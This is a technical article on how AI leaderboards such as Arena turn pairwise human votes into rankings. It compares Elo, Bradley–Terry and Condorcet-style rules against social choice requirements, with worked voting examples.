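# Ranking AI models from pairwise human votes: what social choice theory requires and which methods meet it

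## What the votes record and what a fair ranking rule should satisfy

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models. Many leaderboards score models on fixed tests with known answers. On others, people read two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer, and a formula turns these choices into a ranking. The largest leaderboard of this kind is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Companies that train language models also use similar data to fit a reward model, which scores the language model's answers during training.

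Social choice theory studies voting rules, including those that turn many people's choices into one ranking. It goes back to the 1780s, when the French mathematicians Borda and Condorcet defended rival ways of electing a winner. Its results apply to AI models as much as to politicians. Several requirements that seem fair cannot all hold at once, so anyone who builds a leaderboard gives up at least one of them, even if they don't realize it.

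### From a prompt to a table of win rates

Arena calls each comparison a battle. The user types a prompt, the site sends it to two models, and both answers appear side by side without the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, explains that users can ask whatever they like because the site sets no prompts of its own. Users who cannot decide after the first answers can keep chatting with both models. They can vote for either side or choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names and, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), draws two new models for the next prompt.

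According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the user cast it while the models were still anonymous, though one person may vote as often as they like. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists further filters, which remove duplicate votes, conversations that leak a model's identity, and users with statistically odd voting patterns. The changelog also records that Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles since March 2026 and has counted the resulting votes since May. Arena found that these votes reflected two biases as well as users' preferences: users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the earlier part of the chat. It now corrects for both statistically.

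For any two models, the pairwise win rate is the share of votes between them that one of them wins. Put every pair together and the result is a square table. Here are three models from the table that Chiang and colleagues published in 2024, with the number of battles in brackets:

| Win rate of row against column | Claude 2.1 | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | – | 58% (74) | 49% (351) |
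| Gemini Pro | 42% (74) | – | 54% (564) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% (351) | 46% (564) | – |

The number of battles varies widely between pairs of models. GPT-4 Turbo met Claude 2.1 in 3,053 battles, while Gemini Pro met the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in only 30. Much of this variation is deliberate, since the site steers battles towards the pairs whose order is most uncertain. As a result, some cells of the table are reliable, while others are close to guesses.

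### Arena's size and why the ranks matter

Arena started in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Across all its leaderboards, which now cover images, video, code and more, Arena (2026) counted over 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users in June.

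The nine million votes are spread over 427 models, which form 90,951 pairs, so each pair has about 100 votes on average. Many early models presumably left the site before the current ones arrived, so many pairs must have no votes. Scores at the top of the ranking are also close. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the runner-up, and the models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another. On Arena's chess-style scale, a model with a seven-point lead is expected to win about 51% of battles. On software and IT prompts, which supply a third of the text votes, Carbon led by only one point (Arena, 2026).

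A lot of money depends on these small gaps. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes Arena as the de facto public leaderboard for leading language models, with influence on funding, launches and publicity. Arena became a company in 2025 and took its present name in January 2026. That month Reuters reported that it was valued at $1.7 billion, triple its valuation about eight months earlier. By October the valuation was $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena's revenue comes from a service, launched in September 2025, that sells model developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how users judge their models. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put that revenue at $100 million a year by June 2026. Arena therefore ranks some of its own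 customers, which is another reason to want a ranking rule whose properties outsiders can check.

### Models as candidates, users as voters

To apply voting theory, we treat each model as a candidate and each user as a voter with a ranking of all the models in mind. The list of those rankings is called the profile. In a battle, one voter compares two models.

Someone may prefer one model for debugging and another for wedding speeches. No single ranking describes that person, so the user is not quite the right unit to treat as a voter. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) solves this by making the task part of the voter's type, so that the same person with two different tasks counts as two voters. But the electorate then depends on what people happen to ask, and a surge in coding prompts changes the result just as a surge of new voters would.

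A leaderboard doesn't collect the profile, which is the set of every voter's full ranking of the models. The 2024 data contained 243,329 battles from 90,051 users, an average of fewer than three each. No sorting procedure can guarantee a full ranking of 427 models from fewer than about 3,100 comparisons, so no user will supply one by voting in battles. A leaderboard therefore can't use rules that need whole ballots, such as plurality (count the first choices) or instant runoff (repeatedly drop the candidate with the fewest first choices).

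A more serious problem is that quite different electorates can produce the same table. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In a split electorate, 60% of users rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In a mixed electorate, ten equal-sized groups have varied tastes. The alphabetically earlier model wins every pair by 60 to 40 in both electorates, so any rule that uses only the table must return the same ranking for both, and the natural one is alphabetical. If each user then tries the top three models, everyone in the mixed electorate finds their favourite among them, but 40% of users in the split electorate get the three they like least.

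The table also cannot prove that two models are clones, meaning that every voter ranks them next to each other. Suppose one voter ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Every pair is tied, and B and C are clones. If the two voters instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair is still tied, but B and C are never adjacent. The table can still rule clones out, because clones must have the same win rate against every third model.

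The votes also don't record how strongly a user prefers an answer. A user who finds one answer slightly crisper and a user who finds the other dangerous each cast one vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to get a large crowd to grade on a consistent scale.

### Eight requirements

An example with five voters can illustrate most of what theorists ask of a ranking rule. Three voters rank the models A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. The Borda count, used here as a test case, ranks models by their average win rate against all the others. A wins 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. C wins 40% against A and 0% against B, for an average of 20%. Borda's ranking is therefore B, A, C.

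*Pareto optimality* requires the rule to rank one candidate above another if every voter prefers the first. All five voters here prefer B to C, and Borda ranks B above C. This is the weakest of the requirements on a leaderboard, because a model rarely wins every battle against a rival.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. The *Condorcet criterion* requires a rule to rank that candidate first whenever one exists. Here A is the Condorcet winner, beating B and C by three votes to two each, but Borda ranks it second. *Pairwise majority consistency* applies to the whole order. If all the majority preferences fit one ranking, the rule must return that ranking. The majorities here fit A, B, C, so Borda fails this requirement too. A rule can meet the Condorcet criterion and still fail pairwise majority consistency by ranking the winner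 first but misordering the rest, which matters to developers whose models rank lower.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the order of two candidates depend only on votes between those two. Suppose the two B supporters change their minds only about C and now rank the models B, A, C. Nobody has changed their view of A against B, but A's average rises to 80% while B's stays at 70%, so Borda now ranks A first. On a leaderboard, this kind of failure means your model can drop below a rival because of votes on a third company's model.

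*Independence of clones* is a narrower requirement. Adding or removing a clone must not change the result among the other candidates. B and C are clones because they are next to each other in all five of the original rankings. Without C, A beats B by three to two, but when C is included, Borda ranks B above A. The owner of B therefore gains by entering C, a slightly worse version of B.

Two further requirements concern the effect of extra support. *Monotonicity* means that a candidate never falls because some voters moved it up. Borda satisfies this requirement, but instant runoff does not, as an example with 17 voters shows. Six voters rank the candidates A, B, C; two rank them B, A, C; four rank them B, C, A; and five rank them C, A, B. C has the fewest first choices and drops out, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the two voters with B, A, C move A to the top, B drops out instead, and the extra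 support makes A lose to C by 9 to 8.

*Participation* means that no voter gets a worse result by casting an honest vote than by not voting. Instant runoff also fails this criterion. In the second election, eight voters ranked the candidates A, B, C, and their last choice, C, won. If five of them had stayed home, A would have dropped out first and B would have won. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more candidates and enough voters, no rule that picks a single winner can satisfy both participation and the Condorcet criterion.

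*Strategy-proofness*, the last of the eight, requires that no voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. In the earlier example with five voters, B wins under the Borda count. If one of the three A supporters pretends to rank B last, B's average falls from 70% to 60% and A ties for first place.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some of these requirements are incompatible. Suppose there are at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, each voter may hold any ranking, and the rule must return a complete ranking without cycles for every combination of voters' rankings. If the rule satisfies Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it is a dictatorship, meaning that the rule ranks one candidate above another whenever one particular voter does, whatever the other voters prefer.

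The theorem also applies to leaderboards that use only the table of win rates. The full profile determines that table, so any rule that ranks models from the table is also a rule that ranks them from the profile. So no leaderboard that takes more than one user's preferences into account and respects unanimity can guarantee, without further conditions, that its order of two models depends only on users' preferences between those two.

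Arrow's theorem shows only that a failure exists for some profile of voter preferences, which need not resemble real data. If the majorities among actual users form a consistent order, ranking by majority gives a complete ranking in which each pair's order depends on that pair alone. How often this happens is an empirical question. The theorem is also a poor defence of a leaderboard that rewards duplicate entries, because independence of clones is much weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives and some reasonable rules satisfy it. The theorem would not apply in this form if users gave meaningful scores out of ten instead of rankings, but Arena does not collect such scores.

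### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the matching result for strategic voting. It applies to rules that pick a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, when voters may submit any ranking and at least three candidates can each win under some set of rankings. Any such rule that is strategy-proof is a dictatorship, meaning that the winner is always the same voter's favourite among the candidates that can win.

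Voters can still have a reason to misreport their preferences when a ballot is a single comparison. Suppose a user thinks C is the best model, A the second best and B the worst, and knows that A and C are close rivals for first place. When shown answers from A and B, the user prefers A's, but voting for B would lower A's standing and so help C.

In practice, an ordinary Arena user has little to gain from voting dishonestly, because the models are anonymous, the site picks the pair, and each vote is one of nine million. The theorem proves that a profitable lie exists in some situation, but not how often one arises or whether a voter could recognise it. It also does not cover the more serious threats to a leaderboard. It assumes that each voter has one ballot, so it does not describe someone who identifies models by their style and votes hundreds of times. And it assumes a fixed list of candidates,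 whereas developers choose which models to enter on Arena. A rule could be hard for dishonest voters to manipulate and still favour a developer who submits the same model five times.

### Is there a true ranking to find?

How much weight these requirements deserve depends on what the votes are evidence of, and researchers disagree about that.

On one view, votes are noisy measurements of a model's real quality. Chiang and colleagues write that each model has "a true score", and they treat ranking as statistical estimation. They fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one score and predicts win rates from the differences between scores. A good method, on this view, recovers the true order from as few votes as possible and reports its margin of error accurately. Collecting more votes solves most problems. If A is truly better and each vote picks it with probability 55%, a majority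 of 100 votes will favor A about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 votes will do so more than 99.9% of the time.

Haghtalab and colleagues start from the other view. People want different things from a model, such as brevity or thoroughness, caution or creativity, and there may be no single quality that explains their votes. Suppose 55% of users firmly prefer A and 45% firmly prefer B. A million more votes would measure that split very precisely, but the 45% still wouldn't be wrong about what they like. A more accurate estimate can't settle how to treat them, because there is no correct ranking to estimate. The eight requirements instead test whether a rule treats voters and candidates acceptably.

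The two camps are closer on the statistics than this suggests. Chiang and colleagues define the true score as the Bradley–Terry score that best fits the whole population of votes, so it exists even when users disagree with one another. They also use error margins that remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The camps disagree about whether that score is worth estimating. Haghtalab and colleagues argue that when users differ enough, it need not represent what people want in any meaningful way.

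If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the choice of rule would hardly matter. An AI model with a higher score would win a majority against every lower-scored one and have a higher average win rate, so with enough votes Bradley–Terry, Borda and majority rule would all return the same order. The rules can give different orders when Bradley–Terry is wrong or the votes are few, and it is hard to tell from a small table which is the cause. For example, in the 2024 table, Claude 2.1 beat Gemini Pro, Gemini Pro beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat Claude 2.1. This might be a real majority cycle, which no single score per model can reproduce. But GPT-3.5 Turbo won only 51% of the 351 votes against Claude 2.1, where chance alone moves the figure by two or three points either way, and Claude 2.1's win over Gemini Pro rests on 74 battles.

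## Scoring models with Elo and Bradley–Terry

Arena began scoring models in 2023 with Elo, the rating system used in competitive chess. That December it switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. Both predict the winner of a battle with the same curve, and Arena reports both on the same scale, so many people still call its scores "Elo". But the two methods calculate scores from votes differently, which can change the ranking.

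### Elo and the order of games

Elo keeps a running rating for each player. Before a game between A and B, it predicts A's score from the two ratings:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 0.5, and a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1. After the game, A's rating changes by

$$K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The organiser chooses K, which sets how fast ratings move. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the usual chess values as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

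Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, K is 32, and each wins ten games against the other. If A's ten wins all come first, B finishes about 130 points ahead. If B's wins come first, A finishes ahead by the same margin. Giving recent games more weight makes some sense in chess, where a player who has just won ten in a row has probably improved, but an AI model with fixed weights doesn't improve between games.

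Real votes arrive in a mixed order, so the effect of order is usually much smaller, but it still matters for closely matched models. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 games between two models and shuffled the same results into different orders. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, its lead was stable. Near 50%, the ranking from a single order was unreliable, especially with a higher K. Averaging over at least 100 orders mostly solved the problem.

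Arena did something similar in its first months. Chiang and colleagues explained in December 2023 that they had computed Elo ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes because the ordinary ratings were too unstable. This steadied the scores, but the error margins were too wide because they included the noise that Elo itself adds.

### Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

A leaderboard has the full record of battles, so it doesn't need a running total. It can look for the scores that best fit all the votes at once. In the Bradley–Terry model, each model $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

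$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If $i$ has beaten $j$ in $w_{ij}$ battles, the probability of the whole record, called the likelihood, is

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i \neq j} \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)^{w_{ij}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make this number as large as possible. The number is a product, which is the same in any order, so the order of the battles no longer affects the scores.

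Standard software can fit the Bradley–Terry model as a logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) sets out the usual format. Each battle is one row, with +1 in the first model's column, −1 in the second's and 0 everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost. The regression's coefficients are the models' scores.

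Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction, so the software needs a convention for setting the zero point. It may also need a small penalty on large scores, because otherwise a model that has won all its battles would get an infinite score.

Each Elo update is a small step towards a higher Bradley–Terry likelihood, using only the latest battle. Arena notes in a post on extensions of the two methods that scores updated this way never converge. They keep moving with each vote, which is useful if the competitors are changing but a drawback if they aren't.

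Bradley–Terry assumes that a model's strength doesn't change over time. When Arena switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry, Chiang and colleagues therefore separated the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, whose votes they had previously pooled. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. The researchers could not tell how much of the gap came from a difference between the models themselves, because the March version was removed from the site before many newer models were added, and the users may also have changed.

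### Points and ties

To get chess-style points, a leaderboard multiplies the scores by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces Arena's early code, which uses a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting value of 1,000. On this scale, a 10-point lead means an expected win rate of 51.4%, a 100-point lead 64% and a 400-point lead 91%. Arena's post on extensions describes the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, which gives the chess scale only if the scores are already in base-10 logarithms. If they are in natural logarithms, as in the formula above, a 400-point lead would mean odds of 2.7 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

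Plain Bradley–Terry does not model ties. Chiang and colleagues count each one as half a win and half a loss, which brings the two models' scores closer together. If A wins 40 battles against B, loses 20 and ties 40, this rule gives A an expected score of 60% and a lead of 70 points. Leaving out the ties would give A 67% and a lead of 120 points. Both figures are valid, but the first predicts A's average score in a battle, while the second predicts how often A wins when users have a preference. Arena now mixes data with and without ties, because the battles it creates from ordinary chats produce only a vote for one side or a skip, and Arena discards the skips.

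### Error margins and tied ranks

Arena shows a 95% confidence interval next to each score. Until July 2025 it used the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the recorded votes, refits the scores on each and measures how much they vary. According to its changelog, it now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. Chiang and colleagues recommended such a formula, the "sandwich" estimate, in 2024. It uses the actual spread of the prediction errors, which makes it robust to a wrong model. In its standard form it treats battles as independent, although one user can vote many times.

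Under the rule in the 2024 paper, a model's rank on Arena was one plus the number of models whose entire interval lay above its own, so several models could share first place. Arena now gives each model its own "raw rank" in order of score, so the rank column has no ties. A separate "rank spread" shows the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow.

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this is a poor test of whether one is better. The package page for LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboards, lists scores for ten models from 2025. The interval for OpenAI's o3 is 1073 to 1086, and the interval for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is 1055 to 1067. These don't overlap, so o3 is quite clearly ahead. Yet under Arena's rule, o3's spread among these ten models runs from 2nd to 9th and Flash's from 6th to 10th, so they count as tied. The spreads are wide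 because nearby models have overlapping intervals. The scores and their intervals are a better way to compare two particular models.

### What Arena uses now

Arena's vote-based leaderboards use Bradley–Terry. An older version of Arena's FAQ named Elo as the method, which explains some of the confusion, but the current version names Bradley–Terry and calls it similar to Elo. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes the current software as Bradley–Terry put on Elo's scale. LMArena has published that software, so outsiders can rerun the calculation on the votes it releases. The newer Agent leaderboard differs because it ranks models partly on behaviour such as retries and file downloads.

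The current regression includes extra columns, some of which describe the style of the answers to separate a model's score from the effect of its presentation. Others adjust for biases in votes from converted chats. Battles against retired models stay in the data because they still provide information about the remaining models.

Arena also weights the battles, because the site matches some pairs far more often than others. Chiang and colleagues divide each battle's weight by the probability that the site would choose that pair. If it draws one pair ten times as often as another, each battle between the more common pair counts a tenth as much. This is meant to estimate the scores the leaderboard would have if every pair met equally often. In July 2025, Arena announced an improved version of this weighting and warned that it widens the error margins, since a few votes between rarely matched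 models now get large weights.

### Why equal sampling gives the Borda order

If every pair has the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry gives the Borda order, which ranks models by average win rate. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for unlimited data and pairs chosen uniformly at random. The same argument works for a finite set of votes if each pair has an equal number.

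Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of votes that $i$ won against $j$. At the best fit, a small change in $\theta_i$ cannot raise the likelihood, so the derivative of its logarithm with respect to $\theta_i$ is zero. With equal counts, that condition is

$$\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Each model's predicted win rates must add up to the same total as its actual win rates, but the individual predictions can be wrong.

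Now add ½ to both sides. On the right, this ½ equals $\sigma(\theta_i - \theta_i)$, the chance that a model would beat itself, so the sum now runs over all the models:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} = F(\theta_i), \qquad F(x) = \sum_{\text{all } j} \sigma(x - \theta_j)$$

Because $F$ is the same for every model and always rises with $x$, one model scores higher than another exactly when its actual win rates have a higher total, and so a higher average.

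The proof requires a curve that always rises. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) studies a version whose curve can have flat stretches, where two models with different scores may have the same average, and recommends ranking by the average instead. The proof still holds with the usual penalty on large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that this penalty only adds a multiple of $\theta_i$ to the right-hand side, which still rises with the score. Arena's extra columns break the exact match, because they make the predicted win rates depend on more than the scores.

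### An example with 100 voters

Suppose 55 of 100 voters rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, the other 45 rank them B, C, A, and every voter votes once on each pair.

With only A and B on the leaderboard, A beats B 55 to 45 and leads by 35 points. Then C joins, losing 55 to 45 to A and 100 to 0 to B. The average win rates are now 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C. Bradley–Terry ranks B first, 92 points ahead of A, and puts C 172 points below A. Adding C has shifted the gap between A and B by 127 points, even though the votes between A and B are the same.

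| Battle | Actual win rate | Win rate predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are off by 18 percentage points, but the errors cancel in each model's total. A's actual and predicted rates both add up to 1.10, and B's both add up to 1.45. More votes wouldn't help, because the Bradley–Terry equations only require these totals to match, and they already do. No set of three scores can match this table, because A would have to be level with C and slightly ahead of B, while B was far ahead of C.

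A ranking by majority wins would put A first, since A beats both B and C. C is also a clone of B, so B's owner could have gained the lead by entering C.

There is still a case for putting B first, because all 100 voters rank B first or second, while 45 rank A last. B is the model to choose if you want the one that does best against a randomly chosen rival. But the scores are misleading if you are choosing between A and B, because they predict that most people will prefer B when most prefer A.

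### When some pairs meet more often

With unequal numbers of votes, each pair enters the equation in proportion to its count $n_{ij}$:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\, p_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\, \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

Each model now has its own mix of opponents on the right-hand side, so no single function $F$ applies to all of them and the proof fails. The same 100 voters can then produce different leaders, depending on which battles the site runs:

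| Battles in the data | Result for A and B |
|---|---|
| Only A against B | A leads by 35 points |
| All three pairs equally often | B leads by 92 points |
| A against B ten times as often as each other pair | A leads by 18 points |
| A against B and A against C equally often, B against C never | A leads by 35 points |

In this example, A ranks first once A and B battle more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. Such ratios are common on a real leaderboard, as Arena's 2024 battle counts show.

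Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the site's reweighting keeps scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it uses. That is roughly right in large samples if every pair has some chance of meeting and the target is the score under equal sampling. The choice of target can change the ranking. Reweighting the third row of the table gives back the second row, which moves B from 18 points behind to 92 points ahead. In the plain model, choosing Arena's correction for uneven sampling also means choosing to rank by Borda.

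No weighting can supply the missing votes for two models that voters have never compared, such as a new model and one that retired years ago. In principle, missing pairs can even reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose 100 voters rank four models, with 80 ranking them A, B, C, D, ten ranking them D, A, B, C and ten ranking them B, C, D, A. All 100 prefer B to C, but the site has only compared A with B, A with D and C with D. A beats B by 90 to 10, which puts B 382 points below A. A beats D by 80 to 20, which puts D 241 points below A. C beats D by 90 to 10, which puts C 382 points above D and therefore 141 above A. The leaderboard then shows C 523 points ahead of B. A busy site has many more links between its models, so errors this large are unlikely, but the example shows how much the scores rely on the Bradley–Terry model when direct votes are missing.

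### Which requirements the method meets

When every pair has the same number of votes, plain Bradley–Terry meets and fails the same requirements as Borda. It is Pareto optimal, because a model that everyone prefers to another must have the higher average win rate. That guarantee no longer holds when pairs are missing, as the last example showed.

Like Borda in the earlier five-voter example, Bradley–Terry fails independence of clones, independence of irrelevant alternatives, pairwise majority consistency and the Condorcet criterion. In the 100-voter example, the Condorcet winner A finishes second. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise concludes that reward models fitted this way can fail to rank first an answer that beats every alternative head to head.

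Monotonicity holds even with uneven sampling. If one of a model's losses becomes a win, its score rises at least as much as any other model's, so it can't fall in the ranking.

Borda satisfies participation when people submit whole rankings, but a leaderboard collects single battles, where an honest vote can hurt the voter. Suppose A and B are nearly tied and a user ranks the models A, B, C. If the site shows this user B and C, an honest vote for B can lift B above A, a worse result for the user than not voting. The method also isn't strategy-proof, since a dishonest vote for C would help A. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who supply training data for reward models have the same incentive.

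### The case for Bradley–Terry

Bradley–Terry needs far less data than estimating a win rate for every pair of models, because it estimates only 426 score differences for Arena's 427 models. If its assumptions hold, maximum likelihood estimates the scores from a large set of votes about as precisely as any method can, and the resulting ranking approaches the true order as votes accumulate, under any sampling scheme.

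Elo and Bradley–Terry also take the strength of opponents into account. A model that wins 76% of its battles against a 1,000-point rival scores about 1,200, while one that wins half its battles against a 1,300-point rival scores 1,300. A plain win rate would wrongly rank the first model higher. This is probably the strongest argument for using these methods on a leaderboard that adds new models every week and has to rank them before each has met all the others.

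Indirect comparisons are less accurate than direct ones. After 100 battles between two evenly matched models, the estimated gap between their scores has a standard error of about 35 points. If A and C have never met, but each has fought 100 such battles with B, the standard error for the gap between A and C is about 49 points. Additional indirect comparisons through other models reduce this error. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) describes an exact version of this idea, in which battles behave like resistors in an electrical network and the error depends on the resistance between two models. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) warns that scores may become unstable when few battles connect the models.

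It is less clear how well this works on real votes. A study described in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) found that Bradley–Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, and that it could overrate new models. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results when some models had more comparisons than others. Elo's results depended heavily on its settings. Unlike Elo, Bradley–Terry has no K to choose, so two people with the same votes and the same weights should get the same scores.

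The result is also easy to read. One number per model gives a ranking and a predicted win rate for any two models, including pairs that users have never compared. The full table of win rates represents the votes more faithfully, but few people choosing a model would read it. Anyone can check the predictions against the votes. If the scores predict that the first model in a pair will win 37% of the time, but users choose it 55% of the time over thousands of battles, a single score per model leaves out information that a buyer would want.

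## Ranking models by majority wins

A leaderboard can also rank models without fitting scores, using only which model most users preferred in each pair and by how much. Voting theorists call most rules of this kind Condorcet rules, because they put the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. They differ in how they rank models when there isn't one, usually because the majorities form a cycle.

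All of these rules start from the margin, which is the number of votes for one model minus the number for the other. Unless stated otherwise, each pair in the examples has 100 votes, so a 60–40 win has a margin of 20.

### Five procedures

Copeland's rule, from 1951, is the simplest. It gives a model one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie, then ranks the models by total points. A 51–49 win counts as much as a 99–1 win.

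Kemeny's rule, from 1959, compares every possible ranking of the models and picks the one that agrees with the most votes. A vote agrees with a ranking if it favours the model that the ranking places higher. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024) note in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* that the result is the most likely true order if each vote is a noisy report of one correct ranking. The noise model behind this goes back to Condorcet and assumes that a voter is as likely to misjudge the best model against the worst as to misjudge two neighbours in the ranking, whereas Bradley–Terry assumes that mistakes become rarer as the gap in scores grows.

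Nicolaus Tideman's ranked pairs, from 1987, builds the ranking from the clearest results down:

1. List the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Fix the winner of the first pair above the loser.
3. Go down the list doing the same, but skip any result that would close a circle with those already fixed.
4. Read off the order.

Schulze's rule, published in 2011, ranks models using chains of wins. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a path from A to C, and its strength is the smallest margin along the way. Model X ranks above model Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X.

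A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. Imagine a game in which two players each name a model, and the player whose model wins the head-to-head vote collects the margin from the other. The lottery is a way of choosing at random that no opponent can beat on average. If $p_i$ is the probability of model $i$ and $M_{ij}$ is its margin over model $j$, the condition is

$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every model } j$$

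*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates this as a guarantee that a model drawn from the lottery has at least a 50% chance of beating any fixed rival. Such a lottery always exists. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), there is normally only one, though ties can produce several.

In the earlier example with 55 and 45 voters, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 100 to 0. Copeland gives A two points, B one and C none. Kemeny's total is 210 for the order A, B, C and 200 for the Bradley–Terry order, B, A, C. Ranked pairs and Schulze also return A, B, C, and the maximal lottery picks A with certainty. Without C, A still beats B, so all five rules still put A first.

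The four rules that return rankings also meet pairwise majority consistency. If all the majorities fit one order, Copeland's points fall by one at each step down that order, and no other order has a higher Kemeny total. Ranked pairs then skips no results, and Schulze finds no path of majority wins from a lower model to a higher one.

### A cycle worked through

Suppose 100 voters rank three other models like this:

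| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | A, B, C |
| 25 | B, C, A |
| 15 | C, A, B |
| 15 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45, so there is no Condorcet winner.

Bradley–Terry ranks the models in order of their average win rates, which are 55% for B, 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. Its scores put B 12 points ahead of A, and A 47 points ahead of C. These scores predict that A will win 48% of its battles against B, but A wins 60%.

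Under Copeland's rule each model has one win, so all three tie.

Kemeny's rule compares six orders:

| Order | Votes that agree |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 + 45 + 70 = 175 |
| B, C, A | 70 + 40 + 55 = 165 |
| B, A, C | 40 + 70 + 45 = 155 |
| C, A, B | 55 + 30 + 60 = 145 |
| A, C, B | 45 + 60 + 30 = 135 |
| C, B, A | 30 + 55 + 40 = 125 |

The winner is A, B, C. The Bradley–Terry order comes third.

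Ranked pairs first places B above C, a win with a margin of 40, and then A above B, a win with a margin of 20. It skips C's win over A, which has a margin of only 10, because placing C above A would create a cycle. The ranking is A, B, C.

Under Schulze's rule, the path from A to B has strength 20. The only path from B to A goes through C and has strength 10, the smaller of 40 and 10. The path from A to C through B has strength 20, while C's direct win over A has strength 10. The path from B to C has strength 40, and the path from C to B has strength 10. The ranking is again A, B, C.

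For the maximal lottery, let the three probabilities be $a$, $b$ and $c$. The lottery must not lose on average to A, to B or to C, which gives three conditions:

$$10c \ge 20b, \qquad 20a \ge 40c, \qquad 40b \ge 10a$$

So $c$ is at least $2b$, $a$ is at least $2c$, and $4b$ is at least $a$. All three can hold only if $c = 2b$ and $a = 4b$. The lottery therefore picks A with probability 4/7, C with 2/7 and B with 1/7.

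The case for putting A first is that any ranking of these models has to overrule some majority, and this one overrules the smallest. But 55 of the 100 voters prefer C to A. B is the better choice for someone who wants the model that does best against a randomly chosen rival, as Bradley–Terry suggests. The majority rules instead order the models to overrule as little of the head-to-head evidence as possible.

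### Which requirements each rule meets

The same cycle shows why some of these rules fail independence of clones. Suppose C's owner enters a copy that every voter ranks just below C. B now beats C and the copy, C beats A and the copy, and A still beats only B. Copeland's three-way tie becomes a tie between B and C, and A drops below them even though no voter has changed how they rank A and B.

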